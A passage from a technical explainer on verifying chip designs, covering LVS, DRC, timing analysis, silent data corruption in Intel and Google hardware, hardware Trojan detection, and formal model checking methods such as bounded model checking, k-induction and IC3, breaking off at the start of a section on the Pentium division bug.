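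Next, the tool traces the connections. The deck lists the layers that conduct to each other: diffusion and polysilicon to contacts, contacts to the first metal layer, and so on upwards. Shapes that touch through these layers form a net, a set of pieces that are electrically one. Polysilicon and diffusion do not appear on the list as a pair, because their crossing forms a transistor and not a joint. Text labels in the layout give the nets their names. For the inverter, the tool extracts this circuit:

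| Transistor | Source | Gate | Drain | Silicon underneath | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS | VDD | IN | OUT | NWELL | 1.5 µm |
| NMOS | VSS | IN | OUT | SUBSTRATE | 0.9 µm |

Finally, the tool compares this circuit with the netlist. It treats both as graphs, with transistors and nets as nodes and terminals as links, and looks for a one-to-one matching that preserves every link. Each side here has one PMOS and one NMOS transistor, so the transistors are easy to match. The net connected to both gates in the layout must then match the net connected to both gates in the netlist, and the same goes for the net connected to both drains. In a large circuit, each match narrows the choices for its neighbours in the same way.

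The two graphs needn't be identical at first, because KLayout's script removes nets that connect to nothing and combines devices before comparing them. Two parallel PMOS transistors of 0.75 µm, for example, can count as one of 1.5 µm. Symmetry can allow more than one valid matching. According to the documentation of ORDeC, an open-source design tool, KLayout then picks one and flags it as ambiguous, and ORDeC treats the flag as a warning, not an error.

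Engineers run a ready-made LVS deck for a factory's process. The public code repository foss-eda-tools includes an example command for an open 180-nanometre process. The command takes the layout file, the netlist and options, some of which select the process variant or set the values of its resistors and capacitors. A wrong option can make the deck check the layout against the wrong variant. The example checks a single transistor from the deck's test files.

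### A short circuit and a pair of swapped pins

A stray piece of metal that joins the inverter's input to its output changes the extracted circuit. IN and OUT become one net with four terminals, two gates and two drains, whereas the netlist has two nets with two terminals each. The two circuits can't be matched, so LVS reports an error. DRC may report no error, because the stray metal is a legal wire if it is wide enough and far enough from its neighbours.

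A layout can also pass LVS but fail DRC. If the two wires run only 0.10 µm apart without touching, LVS finds two nets and passes the layout. DRC reports the gap because the factory might print the wires as one.

Swapped pins are harder to spot. If a designer puts the label IN on the drains and OUT on the gates, the extracted graph has the same shape as before. A comparison that ignores names matches the layout's OUT with the netlist's IN and finds no fault. The tool reports an error only if it requires pins with the same name to match. In a complete chip, the mistake would usually show up anyway, because the routing software would connect the incoming signal to the pin labelled IN, which is really the output, and the graph of the whole chip would no longer match the netlist.

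A clean layout-versus-schematic (LVS) result means that the layout has the same connections as the netlist and the same transistor sizes, within a set tolerance. LVS does not check how long a signal takes to travel along a wire, because the netlist represents a 10 µm wire and a 5 mm wire the same way. It also does not check whether a transistor can withstand its voltage for ten years. Engineers need numerical models to answer such questions.

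### Timing, clock crossings and supply voltage

Static timing analysis adds up delays. After a clock tick, a register needs a moment to output its new value. The value then passes through gates and wires and must reach the next register slightly before the next tick, a margin called the setup time. If *T* is the time between ticks, the condition is:

> register delay + logic delay + setup time ≤ T

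At 1 GHz, the clock period *T* is 1,000 picoseconds. A path with delays of 60 and 850 picoseconds and a setup time of 50 picoseconds needs 960, so it passes with 40 to spare. Another condition requires that a signal not arrive so early that it overwrites a value the next register is still storing.

A static timing analysis tool checks every path between registers without test inputs, much as a formal check would, but the delays it uses are estimates. Gate delays come from tables that the makers of the cell library calculated for particular voltages and temperatures. Wire delays come from the resistance and capacitance of the shapes in the layout.

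Engineers also write exceptions by hand. They may declare a "false path", which no signal ever needs to cover in one tick, or a "multicycle path", which signals have several ticks to cover. If a multiplier needs 1,800 picoseconds and the circuit waits two ticks for its result, an exception makes the tool allow 2,000. If someone later changes the RTL so that the circuit reads the result after one tick, the exception becomes wrong, but the timing report still shows a pass. An equivalence check would not reveal the error either, because the RTL and the netlist still agree and neither contains any delays.

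Static timing analysis cannot settle what happens when a signal passes between parts of the chip with unrelated clocks. The signal may change at any moment, including just as the receiving flip-flop samples it. The flip-flop can then hover between 0 and 1 before it settles. Designers usually put a second flip-flop behind the first to give the signal time to settle. A standard formula estimates how often this fails:

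> mean time between failures = e^(t/τ) / (w · f₁ · f₂)

Here *t* is the time the flip-flop has to settle, τ is a constant that describes how fast it settles, *w* is the length of the risky window around each clock tick, *f*₁ is the clock frequency and *f*₂ is how often the signal changes. If τ and *w* are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz and the signal changes 100 million times per second, a settling time of 500 picoseconds leads to a failure about every ten hours. Doubling the settling time increases the interval between failures to roughly 80 million years.

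Clock-domain-crossing tools search the design for crossings that lack a synchronizer. However, a multi-bit number can be misread even if every bit has one, because the bits may arrive on different clock ticks. A counter that moves from 011 to 100 could briefly appear as 111 or 000. Designers avoid this with codes in which only one bit changes at a time, or with a separate signal that indicates when the number is ready.

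Timing also depends on the supply voltage, because gates slow down when it falls. The metal that distributes power has some resistance, so the voltage at the gates drops when many of them switch at once. A current of 10 amperes through 5 milliohms lowers it by 50 millivolts, or about 7 percent of a 0.75-volt supply. Tools can calculate the drop accurately for a given pattern of activity, but nobody can try every pattern, so engineers choose demanding ones or rely on statistical estimates. If a real program makes more gates switch together than they expected, a path that passed timing analysis may be too slow.

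A simulator solves the equations for voltages and currents over time in the analog circuits that equivalence checkers treat as black boxes, but only under chosen conditions. Covering every combination of three transistor speeds, three supply voltages and three temperatures takes 27 runs for a single input signal, without accounting for how the circuit ages.

### Two Intel chips that wore out

On January 31, 2011, Intel announced that it had stopped shipping Cougar Point, the support chip for its new Sandy Bridge processors. Computers with the chip had been shipping for only three weeks. Some of the ports for hard disks and DVD drives could degrade over time. Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost about $700 million.

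In *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*, Shimpi (2011) reports Intel vice president Steve Smith's explanation of the bug. The clock circuit for four of the six SATA ports contained a transistor with a very thin gate oxide, the insulating layer under the gate. Such a transistor switches at a low voltage, but Intel had applied too high a voltage to it. As a result, it leaked more current than expected, and the leakage could grow until the ports failed. Shimpi puts the chance of a port failing within three years of normal use at 5 percent or more.

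*Intel has late metal fix for design error* (Clarke, 2011) reports that Smith told financial analysts the chip had passed rigorous functional tests by Intel and by computer makers. This is plausible because the chip worked correctly when new. Intel found the fault by raising the voltage and temperature, which makes a chip wear out faster.

The transistor was a leftover from an earlier design, so Intel cut off its voltage. TechPowerUp quotes Intel's notice to customers, which describes a minor change to a metal layer that improves lifetime wear-out with "no changes to functionality". By that description, the faulty and repaired chips compute the same function, so equivalence checking could not have distinguished them. Ordinary DRC and LVS would have accepted the transistor if its shapes were legal and the schematic contained the same mistake. Some tools can trace which supply reaches each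 transistor and flag thin oxide on a high voltage, but Intel has not published its layout checks, so it is not public whether they included this one.

The second case is Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors, which became unstable in use. *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* (Hannaford, 2024), Intel's own explanation, traces the problem to a circuit that distributes the clock inside a core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit and shifted the clock's duty cycle, the share of each period for which the signal is 1. Circuits that use both the rising and falling edges then have less time for one of their steps. Intel calls the problem "Vmin shift" because the minimum voltage at which the processor works reliably changes.

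Designers expect some ageing. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) notes that chips have voltage and speed margins to prevent errors from it. These margins depend on assumptions about the voltages and temperatures that a chip will experience. Hannaford lists four situations that could put too much stress on the clock circuit. In one, motherboards exceeded Intel's power guidelines. The other three involved firmware, including microcode, the low-level code that Intel supplies with its processors. The firmware allowed high performance at high temperatures, or requested high voltages too often, even when the processor was almost idle.

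An assumption about the hardware thus depended on code that Intel could change after manufacture. Intel corrected the code in three updates, which can prevent further stress but cannot reverse the wear. DRC, LVS and equivalence checking do not model ageing, so they could not have caught this problem. Intel has not said whether its ageing models were inaccurate or it had applied them to milder conditions.

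### Nvidia's Blackwell and the limits of a legal layout

In August 2024, Nvidia reported that it had changed a mask for its new Blackwell graphics processor to improve the yield, the share of manufactured chips that are usable. The company also set money aside for low-yielding Blackwell material, which contributed to a lower profit margin that quarter. Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that no functional changes had been necessary, Quartz reported. In October, Huang said the problem was entirely Nvidia's fault. "It was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low," he said (Shibu, 2024, *‘100% Nvidia’s Fault’*).

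If the chips that worked had the right function, there was no error for equivalence checking or LVS to find. DRC is the check most relevant to this failure, since its purpose is to keep layouts manufacturable. The first version had probably passed it, because factories normally make masks only from layouts that are clean or have approved waivers. But Nvidia has not published the DRC results or said what it changed in the new mask, so outsiders can't tell whether the factory's rules lacked a condition, a limit was too lenient, or the cause was outside the scope of the rules.

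### Defects in individual chips

A design error affects most or all chips of a type, while a manufacturing defect affects one chip and may be different in the next. All the checks before tape-out examine the design, so they cannot rule out a defect in a particular chip. Manufacturing tests are meant to find those defects.

Some defective chips pass these tests and then calculate wrong results without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which a database was losing files after decompression. The software calculated each file's size before unpacking it. On one machine the result was sometimes 0, so the software skipped the file, and the machine's logs showed no fault.

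The engineers traced the error to core 59 of one processor. It computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 every time, instead of 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². To find the responsible instructions, the engineers had to work through 430,000 lines of machine-level code. Tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors.

Google reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which found a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that the manufacturing tests missed, and that about 1,000 in every million corrupt data silently. The industry aims for at most 100 to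 500 missed defective chips per million.

The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms and was not clearly lower in newer generations. The generations are hard to compare because defects in older platforms have had more time to appear and testing has improved. Mitra and colleagues regard the figures as a lower bound.

These chips fail repeatedly. In tests on two of the platforms, the median faulty processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Faulty machine learning chips had a similar rate during training.

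Even after a chip fails, the cause often remains unknown. Of the chips it removes, Google sends less than 10 percent back to their makers for detailed analysis. The makers could not reproduce the fault in 36 percent of these returns, and Mitra and colleagues suspect that some of these chips may have design bugs instead of defects. Another 29 percent failed tests they had passed when new.

Vavelidou and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, offer a reason such defects are hard to find. The same instruction with the same inputs may give a right result one moment and a wrong one the next, because the result also depends on what else the processor is doing. To demonstrate this, they simulated CVA6, an open-source processor, with one signal forced to stay at 1, so that the processor always treated an instruction's first input as ready. A multiplication that followed a load from memory used 0 instead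 of the loaded value. An identical multiplication immediately afterwards was correct, because the load had finished.

Their tool, ITHICA, uses this inconsistency as a test. It repeats instructions inside ordinary programs and compares the results, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. On more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be defective, it found errors on 100. Its checks caught 39 percent more defective servers than did checks of the same programs' final outputs. Only one server's error appeared in a test that ran a single instruction. The method misses a defect that makes an instruction wrong in the same way every time, but ordinary tests find those more easily. The idea for ITHICA comes from formal verification, where researchers had proved that every hardware error makes an instruction's result inconsistent, makes it consistently wrong, or prevents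 it from arriving in time.

Large AI training jobs make the problem more visible, because one faulty chip can disrupt thousands of others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) lists the interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 graphics processors. Numerical problems and silent data corruption caused 37 of them, or 5.5 percent, though this category includes invalid numbers that may have come from software. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (October 2026) named silent data corruption as one of three new failure modes that appeared when the company began training on AMD's MI350X processors at large scale. After engineers resolved these problems, the rate of failed training runs fell to less than half its peak.

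### Comparing the finished chip with its layout

Differences between a chip and its layout can be deliberate. Most chip companies send their layouts to an outside factory, where someone could add or replace a few gates to create a hidden weakness, known as a hardware Trojan. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared four real chips with their layout files to find out whether such a change would be visible.

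Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test that compared finished chips with altered layout files. The researchers could not alter the chips themselves, so one team made ten small changes to the files for each chip. A second team, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout and searched for cells that did not match. It looked for added gates by checking for contacts where the layout showed only filler, which has no logic function. It looked for replaced gates by comparing each cell's image with a reference image of the same cell type.

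| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three missed changes were replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip, where different cells look more alike and the images were less clear. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues think that a better microscope would help, but the most advanced chips of 2026 have much smaller features than any chip they tested.

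The images do not show the upper wiring layers, so a change made only there would go undetected. The process also destroys the chip, and the result for one sample applies to others only if the factory made them all the same way. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the layout is trustworthy. A Trojan added before tape-out would be in both the layout and the chip, so the two would match.

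## Formal property verification and the limits of a proof

Equivalence checking and LVS compare two descriptions of a chip, so they cannot reveal a mistake that appears in both. Formal property verification compares the RTL with a written statement of how the design should behave and tries to prove that every possible run satisfies it. An adder that ignores its incoming carry will fail this check if someone has written down what the carry should do.

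### Assertions

Engineers, and lately AI systems, often write these statements as SystemVerilog assertions. Suppose a unit that wants to use a shared memory sets the signal *req* (request) to 1, and an arbiter answers by setting *gnt* (grant) to 1. One property of the arbiter could be:

> `assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req |-> ##2 gnt);`

At every rising edge of the clock, if *req* is 1, then *gnt* must be 1 exactly two ticks later, unless a reset intervenes. The arrow means "if … then", and `##2` means "two ticks later". An arbiter that always keeps *gnt* at 1 also satisfies this property, so engineers need further assertions, and it is hard to know when the list is complete.

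The language has two companion statements, `assume` and `cover`. An engineer uses `assume` to state a condition on the inputs that the proof relies on, and `cover` to ask the tool to find a run in which a given event happens.

The tool turns the assertion into a small monitor circuit. Two extra registers store the values of *req* from one and two ticks ago, and an output called *bad* becomes 1 if there was a request two ticks ago and *gnt* is now 0. The tool then only has to check whether *bad* can ever become 1.

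This works because the assertion is a safety property, so a finite run is enough to show a violation. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is a liveness property. No finite run can refute it, because the grant might still come, so a counterexample has to be a run that enters a loop in which the grant never comes. Checking a secrecy property requires comparing two runs of the same design.

### Bounded model checking

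A small counter can illustrate the main proof methods. It has three bits, starts at 0 and adds 1 at every tick, except that it goes from 5 back to 0. The property to prove is that it never reaches 7. Three bits can hold eight values, so the hardware can represent 6 and 7 even though the counter never reaches them. If it held 6, the next tick would take it to 7.

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a limited number of ticks. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed it as an alternative to decision diagrams. It works as follows:

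1. Set the bound *k* to 0.
2. Write a formula for a run of *k* ticks, with one copy of the registers for each moment from 0 to *k*.
3. Ask a SAT solver for a run that starts in an initial state and violates the property at moment *k*.
4. If there is one, report it as a counterexample. Otherwise, increase *k* by 1 and go back to step 2.

If I describes the initial states, T a single clock step and P the property, the formula is:

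> I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and s₀ to sₖ are the states of the run. For the property "never 5", the solver would find no violation until *k* = 5, then return the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. For "never 7", it would find no violation at any bound, so the search would go on forever unless something else stopped it.

The tool may stop once the bound is large enough to cover every state the design can reach. For the counter, that takes five ticks. For a real design, the number is usually unknown or far too large. A 32-bit counter that starts at 0 needs about 4.3 billion ticks to reach its highest value, but a search with a bound of 100 covers only the first 100. Bradley therefore calls the method "practically incomplete" in *Understanding IC3*.

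Bounded model checking is very good at finding bugs. Cimatti (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, reports that industry received it well because it found errors in complex systems that competing methods could not handle. Sheeran, in *SAT-based verification temporal induction*, lists Intel, IBM's SixthSense and the commercial tool JasperGold among the technique's users.

### Proof by induction

Induction can cover runs of any length with two checks. The property must hold in every initial state, and every clock step from a state that satisfies the property must lead to a state that satisfies it. The counter passes the first check because it starts at 0, but it fails the second because 6 satisfies "not 7" and steps to 7. This failure does not refute the property, since the counter never reaches 6.

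Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a stronger method, now called k-induction. It looks at several good states in a row instead of one:

1. Set *k* to 1.
2. Use bounded model checking to make sure that the first *k* states of every run satisfy the property. If one does not, report the counterexample.
3. Ask the solver for *k* consecutive states that satisfy the property, followed by one that violates it. The sequence may start anywhere, even in an unreachable state.
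4. If no such sequence exists, the property holds. Otherwise, increase *k* by 1 and go back to step 2.

With *k* = 1, the solver finds the sequence 6, 7. With *k* = 2, it also has to find a state that steps to 6. No such state exists, because 5 goes to 0, so the proof succeeds.

This proof fails if the counter gets an input that can pause it, so that it keeps its value for a tick. The solver can then return 6, 6, 7, then 6, 6, 6, 7, and so on for every *k*. Sheeran and colleagues fix this by requiring all states in the sequence to be different, which rules out the repeated 6s and makes the proof succeed at *k* = 2 again. This requirement also guarantees that the method gives an answer for any finite circuit, given enough time and memory.

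The number of comparisons between states grows with the square of *k*, and some designs need a very large *k*. Sheeran and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that most of their examples needed only a small one.

Their paper also includes a circuit for which plain induction is enough. Three registers pass a single 1 around in a circle, and the property is that exactly one of them holds a 1. This property describes the reachable states exactly, so no good state can step to a bad one. The counter's property, "never 7", is too weak for that, because it also allows the unreachable value 6. The stronger statement "at most 5" is easier to prove:

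- The counter starts at 0, which is at most 5.
- If the value is at most 5, so is the next one, because 0 to 4 go up by one and 5 goes to 0.
- If the value is at most 5, it is not 7.

Each of these checks covers at most one clock step, but together they prove that the counter never shows 7, however long it runs. "At most 5" is therefore an inductive invariant. It is the only one that works here, because the invariant has to include the six values the counter reaches and exclude 6 and 7. Larger designs usually allow many invariants, and a tool can search for a simple one without computing exactly which states are reachable.

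### How IC3 finds an invariant

The algorithm IC3, also called property-directed reachability, builds an invariant from small pieces. Bradley, who invented it, illustrates this with two numbers, *x* and *y*, which both start at 1. At each step, *y* increases by the old value of *x*, and *x* increases by 1. Plain induction cannot prove that *y* never falls below 1, because it must also cover the state *x* = −1, *y* = 1, which leads to *y* = 0. Proving first that *x* is never negative excludes that state, and the proof about *y* then succeeds.

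Sometimes the facts depend on each other. If *x* instead increases by the old value of *y*, induction can prove neither "*x* is never negative" nor "*y* is at least 1" without the other, so both have to go into the same proof. IC3 can find facts one at a time and also test whether a group of them can be proved together.

To do this, it keeps a series of sets of states called frames, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) give the rules. F₀ contains exactly the initial states, each frame lies inside the next, every state in a frame satisfies the property, and one clock step from any frame leads into the next. Each frame Fᵢ therefore contains every state that the design can reach within *i* ticks, and usually some unreachable ones as well. In outline, the algorithm is:

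1. Check that no initial state violates the property or steps to a violation. Let F₁ contain every state that satisfies the property.
2. Search the last frame for a state that can step to a violation.
3. If there is one, search the frame before it for a state that leads there. Trace such states back until the chain reaches an initial state, which makes it a real counterexample, or comes to a dead end.
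4. At a dead end, exclude the state from the frames. Look for a short condition that rules out many similar states at the same time.
5. When the last frame has no dangerous states left, add a new frame and copy into it every condition that still holds one tick later.
6. If two neighbouring frames are equal, stop, because they are an inductive invariant. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

For the counter, F₀ contains only 0, and F₁ contains 0 to 6. The solver finds that 6 can step to 7. Nothing in F₀ steps to 6, so the tool can exclude 6. In binary, 6 is 110, and the tool can shorten the condition "not 110" to "the first two bits are not both 1", which also excludes 111 and so means "at most 5". This condition also holds one tick later, so F₁ and F₂ become equal and the proof is complete.

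The tool might instead have chosen "the first bit is 0", which means the value is less than 4. That is true after one tick, but it does not carry over to later frames, because 3 is followed by 4. The tool would find 6 again in the next frame and have to look for a better condition.

IC3 makes many small solver queries, each about a single clock step, so it needs relatively little memory. Bradley says it is often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, but that industrial users have used it to find deep bugs that other formal methods missed.

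*k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010), a forerunner of IC3, reports tests of a new program on problems from a 2008 competition. The program proved 325 properties, to the best entrant's 314, but found 234 counterexamples, to 247 for the best tool based on bounded model checking. Because it ran on a faster computer, its time limit was 500 seconds instead of the original 900.

### Certificates in the model checking competition

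The invariant "at most 5" is also a certificate, because anyone can repeat the three checks with a different SAT solver. The search for an invariant can therefore use methods that are not trustworthy on their own. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), for instance, trains a neural network as the certificate and then formally checks the network.

SAT solver competitions showed that certificates could work on a large scale. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025) reports that the main SAT competition has required proofs since 2016. The hardware model checking contest, which began in 2007, paused after 2020 and returned in 2024 with a similar rule. Every tool in its bit-level track, where designs consist of single gates and registers, had to supply evidence for each answer.

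The evidence for a counterexample is a run that a simulator can replay, while the evidence for a proof is a witness circuit, a second circuit that imitates the original and has an inductive property. The checker verifies the witness circuit with five SAT queries. Three check that the initial states, clock steps and property of the two circuits correspond, and two carry out the induction.

A witness circuit is more flexible than a plain invariant. For example, the counter's k-induction proof with *k* = 2 uses two consecutive states. A witness circuit can store the previous value alongside the current one, which turns the proof into an ordinary induction. Yu, Biere and Heljanko (2021) showed how to do this for any k-induction proof, with a circuit whose size grows only in proportion to the size of the design and to *k*.

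Tools also simplify a design before trying to prove anything about it, so their invariants may not fit the original. If a tool skips the start-up phase, for instance, the first few clock ticks need a separate check. In *A Theorem Prover Based Approach for SAT-Based Model Checking Certification*, Sindoni, Pasini and colleagues leave this work to a general theorem prover. They acknowledge that a specialised checker is more efficient, but their approach is easier for the tool's developers.

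Producing certificates did not measurably slow the tools in 2024. Checking them added between 2 and 66 percent to the running time, depending on the tool. Froleyks and colleagues also report that a typical witness circuit was 1.74 times as large as the original design. The largest witness circuit had more than seven million gates for a design with fewer than 2,000, but the checker took less than 15 minutes to check it.

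The rule excluded ABC, which had dominated the bit-level track since 2008, because it could not produce certificates. Froleyks and colleagues ran it on the 2024 problems anyway, and it solved 227 of the 319. The winning tool, rIC3, described in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025), solved 242, even with the time for checking its certificates counted towards the limit. The comparison favours rIC3 somewhat, because this version of ABC was from 2020.

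The certificates exposed many errors. Before the 2024 contest, the organisers tested the tools on randomly generated circuits, and every tool initially produced invalid certificates. The developers fixed many bugs, but 44 of the 1,536 certificates in the contest were still invalid. Eight of these were supposed counterexamples to properties that other tools had proved. An invalid certificate doesn't always mean a wrong answer, but under the old rules, a wrong answer could have gone unnoticed.

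*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports 23 incorrect counterexamples among 833 and nine incorrect proofs among 992 in the bit-level tracks. The tools ran for 900 hours in total, and checking their answers took another 33. The ratio of checking time to running time is not comparable with the 2024 percentages, because the 900 hours include runs that ended without an answer.

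Checking a certificate can also take longer than finding the proof. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a problem that rIC3 solved in 823 seconds, but MiniSat, an older SAT solver, needed more than ten hours for one of the certificate checks. The solver that checks a certificate could also have a bug. SAT solvers can produce proofs of their own, and Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* presents a program that checks such proofs and has been formally proved correct.

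In 2025, tools still did not have to provide certificates for proofs of liveness properties or for proofs in the word-level tracks, where designs contain whole numbers instead of separate bits. Preiner and colleagues planned to require certificates for word-level proofs in the next edition but gave no date for that edition. The September 2026 programme of FMCAD (2026), the conference that hosted the contest in 2024 and 2025, includes papers on certificates but no competition session.

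### State explosion

All these methods have to cope with the number of states. A design with *n* one-bit registers has 2ⁿ possible states, so each extra register doubles the number. Engineers call this growth state explosion. The counter has eight states. A block with 300 register bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A processor core has many thousands of register bits.

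If a tool had a list of every state and every clock step, it could determine whether a bad state is reachable, taking time roughly proportional to the length of the list. But the tool receives a circuit, a compact description of a list that may be exponentially longer than the circuit itself.

Checking a property of a circuit is PSPACE-complete, like sequential equivalence checking. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the input's size, however long the calculation takes. "Complete" means that any problem in this class can be rewritten as a question about whether a circuit satisfies a property. This is possible because a circuit with enough registers can act as a small computer, and the property can be "this computer never outputs yes". A method that was fast for every circuit would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE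 quickly, and researchers doubt that such a method exists.

Checking a given invariant is easier than deciding whether a property holds, as with the retiming invariants that Seufert and Scholl discuss. Some true properties therefore probably have no short invariant. If they all had one, searching for a short invariant would be enough to decide any property, and PSPACE would be no larger than a class that researchers believe is smaller.

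These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. In the 2025 competition, each tool had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per problem. Of 594 bit-level problems, 86 remained unsolved. The problems don't include entire modern processors, though, and engineers who want to verify one have to make the task smaller.

The simplest way to make a proof easier is to leave out logic that cannot affect the property. To check a counter in a large chip, the tool needs only the counter and the signals that influence it. Engineers can also replace part of the design with something simpler, which is called abstraction. For example, they may let a block's outputs take any value at any time. Arm's processor proofs do this with the memory system, within the rules of its interface. The simplified design can do everything the real one can and more, so a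 proof about it also applies to the real design. A counterexample may be a false alarm, because it may rely on behavior the real design cannot produce.

Suppose a neighbouring block sends a *wrap* signal that resets the counter to 0 when it is at 5. If the engineer cuts this block away and lets *wrap* take any value, the counter can go from 5 to 6 and then to 7, and the proof fails. It succeeds again if the engineer assumes that *wrap* is 1 whenever the counter is at 5. The large proof then becomes two smaller ones, one about the counter under this assumption and one showing that the neighbouring block satisfies it.

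Other simplifications remove behaviour. For example, if an engineer shrinks a queue from 64 entries to four, the model will no longer contain a bug that appears only when the 64th entry fills. A proof for the small queue applies to the large one only with a separate argument that the size makes no difference.

### Vacuous passes

An assertion of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If *req* can never become 1 in the model, the request-grant assertion passes even if the arbiter does nothing, which is called a vacuous pass. A common cause is a reset signal with the wrong polarity, which keeps the design in reset for the entire proof. The clause `disable iff (rst)` then switches off the assertion as well.

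The remedy is a cover property, which makes the tool search for a run in which *req* becomes 1 outside reset. If the tool proves that no such run exists, the assertion has passed without being tested. A better cover property describes the whole sequence, a request followed by a grant two ticks later, because finding that run also shows that the arbiter can respond.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. An engineer may add the assertion "if the counter shows 6, the alarm is on" as a precaution, even though the counter should never show 6. Because it never does, the assertion passes vacuously and the cover property fails, as the engineer wants. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the condition was supposed to be reachable.

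A successful cover property provides only one example. The tool may find a request that arrives while the memory is idle, even though the model excludes every request that arrives while the memory is busy. The assertion is not vacuous, but the proof leaves out the cases in which an arbiter is most likely to fail.

### Assumptions that exclude real inputs

Gaps in what a formal proof covers usually come from its assumptions. When a tool returns a counterexample with strange inputs, the engineer often concludes that the rest of the chip would never produce them and adds an assumption to exclude them. If the engineer is wrong, the design is over-constrained, and the proof doesn't cover situations that will occur in the real chip.

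The assumption about the *wrap* signal would fail if the neighbouring block stopped sending the signal in a power-saving mode. The real counter would then continue from 5 to 6 and 7. The proof would remain valid, but it would apply only to a counter whose neighbour never enters that mode.

In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies them all and every property passes, including "0 equals 1". A certificate does not rule this out, because the competition's format considers only runs that meet the stated constraints. If there are none, a witness circuit can pass all five checks whatever the property is. A cover property does reveal a complete contradiction, because the tool cannot find any run that satisfies the property.

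Engineers deal with a partial exclusion by turning the assumption into an assertion about the block that produces the signal. They then use the tool to try to prove that the neighbour sends *wrap* = 1 whenever its input is 5. The proof fails in power-saving mode, and the counterexample shows what went wrong. Teams can also check the assumptions while simulating the whole chip, which may catch a false assumption but cannot prove that one is true.

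Proofs about neighbouring blocks can become circular. For example, two blocks might each pass the other's output straight through, with no register in between. If the second block outputs 0, so does the first, and if the first outputs 0, so does the second. Both proofs succeed, but both outputs could still be 1 when the blocks are connected. The reasoning is sound if each block's behaviour at one clock tick depends only on what the other did at earlier ticks, and if both start correctly.

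Neighbouring blocks cannot guarantee every assumption. A proof may assume, for example, that software never writes a forbidden value to a register, or that a device outside the chip follows a protocol. Engineers can document these conditions or add hardware that rejects bad inputs, but they cannot prove the conditions from the chip's RTL.

### Bounded results

On large designs, a tool often can't complete a proof and reports only that it found no violation within, say, 50 clock cycles. This is normal in industry. So many companies relied on such results that the model checking competition had a track between 2012 and 2017 for tools that could search to the greatest depth. Readers can mistake these results for full proofs when a summary lists both as "passed".

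The value of a bound of 50 depends on the design. A queue that has 64 entries and accepts at most one per tick cannot be full before tick 64, so a 50-tick search cannot show whether it overflows. Engineers can discover this with a cover property, which makes the tool search for the shortest run that fills the queue. For the counter, a bound of 5 is a full proof, because by then the counter has reached every value it can reach.

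Engineers can also test a bound by mutation, putting a deliberate bug into the design and running the check again. If they remove the counter's return from 5 to 0, the counter reaches 7 after seven ticks. The search finds this bug only if its bound is at least 7. If the check misses a mutation, the bound may be too small, an assumption may exclude the bug, or no property may cover it.

Mutation only tests for bugs that a person or program has inserted. Catching a bug that appears after seven ticks doesn't show that a check would catch one that takes 7,000. A full proof has no limit on the number of ticks, but it may still miss a mutation. If the altered counter returns to 0 from 6 instead of from 5, it counts one value too many but still never shows 7. Every method will correctly report that the property "never 7" holds, so the engineer has to add another property, such as "never 6", to catch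 the mistake.

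## The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that Pentium computers gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while older machines got it right. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) describes Intel's handling of the fault. Intel's own tests had already found it that spring, and the company had quietly corrected the design. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. On December 12 IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel offered a replacement to everyone. *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* (Bryant, 1996) puts the charge against Intel's 1994 revenues at $475 million.

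The faulty circuit violated a limit on the size of a remainder. Engineers can write this limit in one line, and a tool can check it using a single step of the division.

### Digits from −2 to 2

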